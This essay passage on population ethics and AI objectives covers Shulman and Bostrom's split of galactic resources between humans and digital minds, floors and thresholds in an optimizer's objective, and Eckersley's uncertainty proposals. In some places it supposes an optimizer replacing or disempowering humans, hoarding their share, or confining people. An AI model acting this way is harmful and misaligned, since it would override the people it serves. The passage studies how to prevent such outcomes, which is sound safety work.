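Shulman and Bostrom take a practical approach to the question of shares by comparing three policies, which they label A, B and C. In the table, we name the policies by what they do so they aren't confused with the two groups of new minds in our example. The table is based on the assumptions that the exchange ratio is 1,000 and that humans who get nothing die.

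| Policy | Value on the total view | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.1% of the best | the best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | the best | 0 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% of the best | 90% of the best or more |

The split policy does so well because value on the total view is proportional to resources, while existing people would soon run out of ways to benefit from more. Giving up 0.01% of resources therefore reduces value on the total view by about 0.01%. By Greaves and Ord's figures, our galaxy has about 100 billion planets. A share of 0.01% would be 10 million planets, or one for every 800 people alive today.

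But someone who wants as many human lives as possible would consider the policy only 0.01% as good as giving humans everything.

A strict maximizer of total welfare rejects the split because it yields only 99.99% of the maximum. Suppose the available resources could support 10¹⁶ human lives. The human share would then support a trillion, but it could instead give new minds as much welfare as 1,000 trillion human lives. The optimizer would therefore count the human share as a loss of welfare equal to 999 trillion human lives.

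Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a deal between sides that don't yet know which will win. If giving humans everything is worth 100 to humans and the split is worth 90, humans should prefer the split to a contest they have less than a 90% chance of winning. Supporters of the total view should prefer it unless they are more than about 99.99% sure to win. Both sides therefore gain from the deal across a very wide range of odds. But once an optimizer has won, it no longer needs the deal, so something else has to make it keep its side of the agreement.

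### A floor, or good enough

The most direct solution is to write a floor into the objective. The optimizer would rank every plan that gives each existing person at least a certain standard of living above every plan that doesn't, and would rank the rest by total welfare. Unlike extra weight for existing people, a floor still protects them as new minds become more efficient at turning resources into welfare.

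The floor should be an amount for each person, since a percentage depends too much on the size of the whole. If the optimizer never got beyond Earth, 0.01% of the planet's resources would support 800,000 people. The floor should also be generous, because anything above it is a loss on the total view and the optimizer would give people no more than it had to. Designers would also have to specify how reliably the optimizer must meet the floor, as they would with a rule against killing. Otherwise, it might use all its resources to guard people and even confine them for their own safety.

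The optimizer could also be designed to stop at "good enough". Greaves and Ord point out that a ranking of outcomes leaves open whether an agent should maximize, satisfice (accept any option above some threshold) or maximize within constraints. With a threshold of 99.99% of the best possible total, the split policy is acceptable. But giving everything to super-beneficiaries is acceptable too, so the objective still licenses replacement. Designers could require the optimizer to choose the acceptable plan that is best for existing people. That would work well in a galaxy but badly on Earth, where the plans that reach the threshold leave enough for only 800,000 people. Applying the floor before the threshold would be safer.

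Stopping at a threshold may also be harder than it sounds. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discusses Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep acquiring resources to make sure it had counted correctly. Similarly, an optimizer trying to ensure it reached its threshold could take the human share as a reserve. Eckersley thinks this is probably easy to avoid, for example by rounding off the estimated probability of success or attaching a small penalty to further actions.

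### Keeping a bargain

If the objective doesn't include a floor, institutions would have to enforce the deal. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and would design later generations to want the same. They consider whether this would be fair to the digital minds. Suppose people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit how many children each person could have, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond. If people could copy themselves, the copies might have to share one vote. Since we would accept such rules for ourselves, they need not be unjust for digital minds.

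Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about designing minds to consent. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to engineering that respect into children's genes. On the other hand, societies already protect minorities whose needs are expensive, and Shulman and Bostrom's examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

These arrangements could restrain a population of competing AIs, but not a single optimizer that could overpower or redesign the majority, so they have to be in place before any agent becomes that powerful.

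People who disagree about the future could also bargain before building anything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how far trade between groups with different moral views could lead to a nearly ideal future. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* applies this to people who want the future to stay recognizably human and people who hope for a "worthy successor". Both want to avoid obvious catastrophes, and they might be able to trade over the rest. They could, for example, agree to the split policy if the first group cares mainly about having a secure place for humans and not about who controls distant galaxies.

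### If the optimizer is unsure which view is right

Designers might hope that moral uncertainty would make an optimizer cautious. Whether it does depends on how the optimizer acts on its uncertainty.

As we saw with the tiny minds, weighting views by their probability lets the total view's larger stakes decide the matter even when that view is improbable. Greaves and Ord also illustrate this with space settlement. Suppose people today accept a 10% lower quality of life for 100 years, and as a result humans settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each settlement has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. In years of life for Earth's whole population, the cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the gain is

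100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 billion.

The gain from settlement under the total view is 100 million times the loss under a view that counts only present people. The optimizer would therefore choose settlement if it considered the total view more than about one 100-millionth as likely as the other view.

This assumes that a unit of welfare has the same value on both views. One could instead give the views equal influence by scoring each view's best option 1 and its worst 0. With the figures for the three policies, the split policy then scores 0.9999*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the total view. It beats both alternatives if *p* is between about 9% and 99.99%. Greaves and Ord find that one view can still overpower others under some methods of this kind, but less easily. The scores also depend on which options are on the list. Adding an option that is horrific on the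 human-centered view moves that view's scores for the other options closer to 1, so the view has less influence on the choice between them.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose a method that doesn't compare stakes across views. It resembles the moral parliament Bentham's Bulldog describes, but each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of drawing one that hardly anyone supports. Even a small group of delegates has something to offer, because every vote it gives up lowers the chance of an outcome that others dislike.

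Suppose the total view has 90 delegates and existing people have 10. Without a deal, there is a 90% chance that super-beneficiaries get everything and a 10% chance that humans do. The split raises what the total view's delegates can expect from about 90% of their best outcome to 99.99%, and what the other delegates can expect from 10% of theirs to 90%, so all 100 should vote for it.

They might settle on a smaller human share, though. The ten delegates gain from any deal worth more than 10% of their best outcome, so the majority could offer them much less than 10 million planets. The result also depends on which views have delegates. Delegates for the prior-existence view would bargain for the people now alive, while those for group prioritarianism would bargain for humanity and might accept its replacement by happier humans.

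Newberry and Ord point out that if three views each have a third of the seats, a majority may prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The outcome could then depend on the order in which the optimizer puts options to a vote. Settling everything in one session would avoid this and prevent a later session from taking back the human share. That would be far too complicated for human beings, but it might be feasible for an optimizer.

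According to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by a simpler rule, which is roughly to split their money among the charities that different moral views recommend, in proportion to how likely they think each view is to be true. An optimizer that did the same with the galaxy's resources, and gave the prior-existence view only a 1% chance, would devote a billion planets' worth to existing people.

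### Eckersley's argument and what followed

Eckersley argued in 2019 that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. He started from the impossibility proofs about population views discussed earlier. In these proofs, each of several compelling conditions requires one outcome to be better than the next, until the last is better than the first. Philosophers usually respond by rejecting one of the conditions, but Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

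He proposed that the machine should be uncertain instead, and worked out how uncertain it would have to be. If it leaves some comparisons open, it must leave open at least two in each cycle, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. If it assigns probabilities to rankings, in a cycle of *n* steps it must give at least one condition at least a 1/*n* probability of being false (25% for a cycle of four steps). This is because every consistent ranking breaks at least one step, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1.

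The machine still needs a way to act. One of Eckersley's suggestions is that it take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the runner-up by some margin of probability, and otherwise ask for supervision. An optimizer evenly divided about replacement would then have to ask, but one that was 90% sure replacement was best would go ahead unless the required margin was above 80 points.

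Later work has continued in this direction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of training AI systems on human preferences, which forces people to choose between two options even when they find them incomparable. It proposes scoring outcomes on several separate scales. Under the "non-Archimedean" utilities of its title, no amount of one good can make up for losing another, as with a strict floor. *Accounting for Context* (2026) discusses how to shape the probabilities an AI assigns to moral views.

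Eckersley ended by conjecturing that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives would disempower others in almost all cases, and that agents with uncertain objectives would not, unless the others probably threatened a wide range of objectives. The first conjecture fits the optimizers considered here, but the second is reassuring only for some kinds of uncertainty. An optimizer could be unsure whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied desire or a list of goods, and whether to follow the total, average or prioritarian view. Nearly every combination of these ranks the ten rich minds above the person. Eckersley's exception would then apply, because people who used resources would hinder almost every objective the optimizer thought might be correct.
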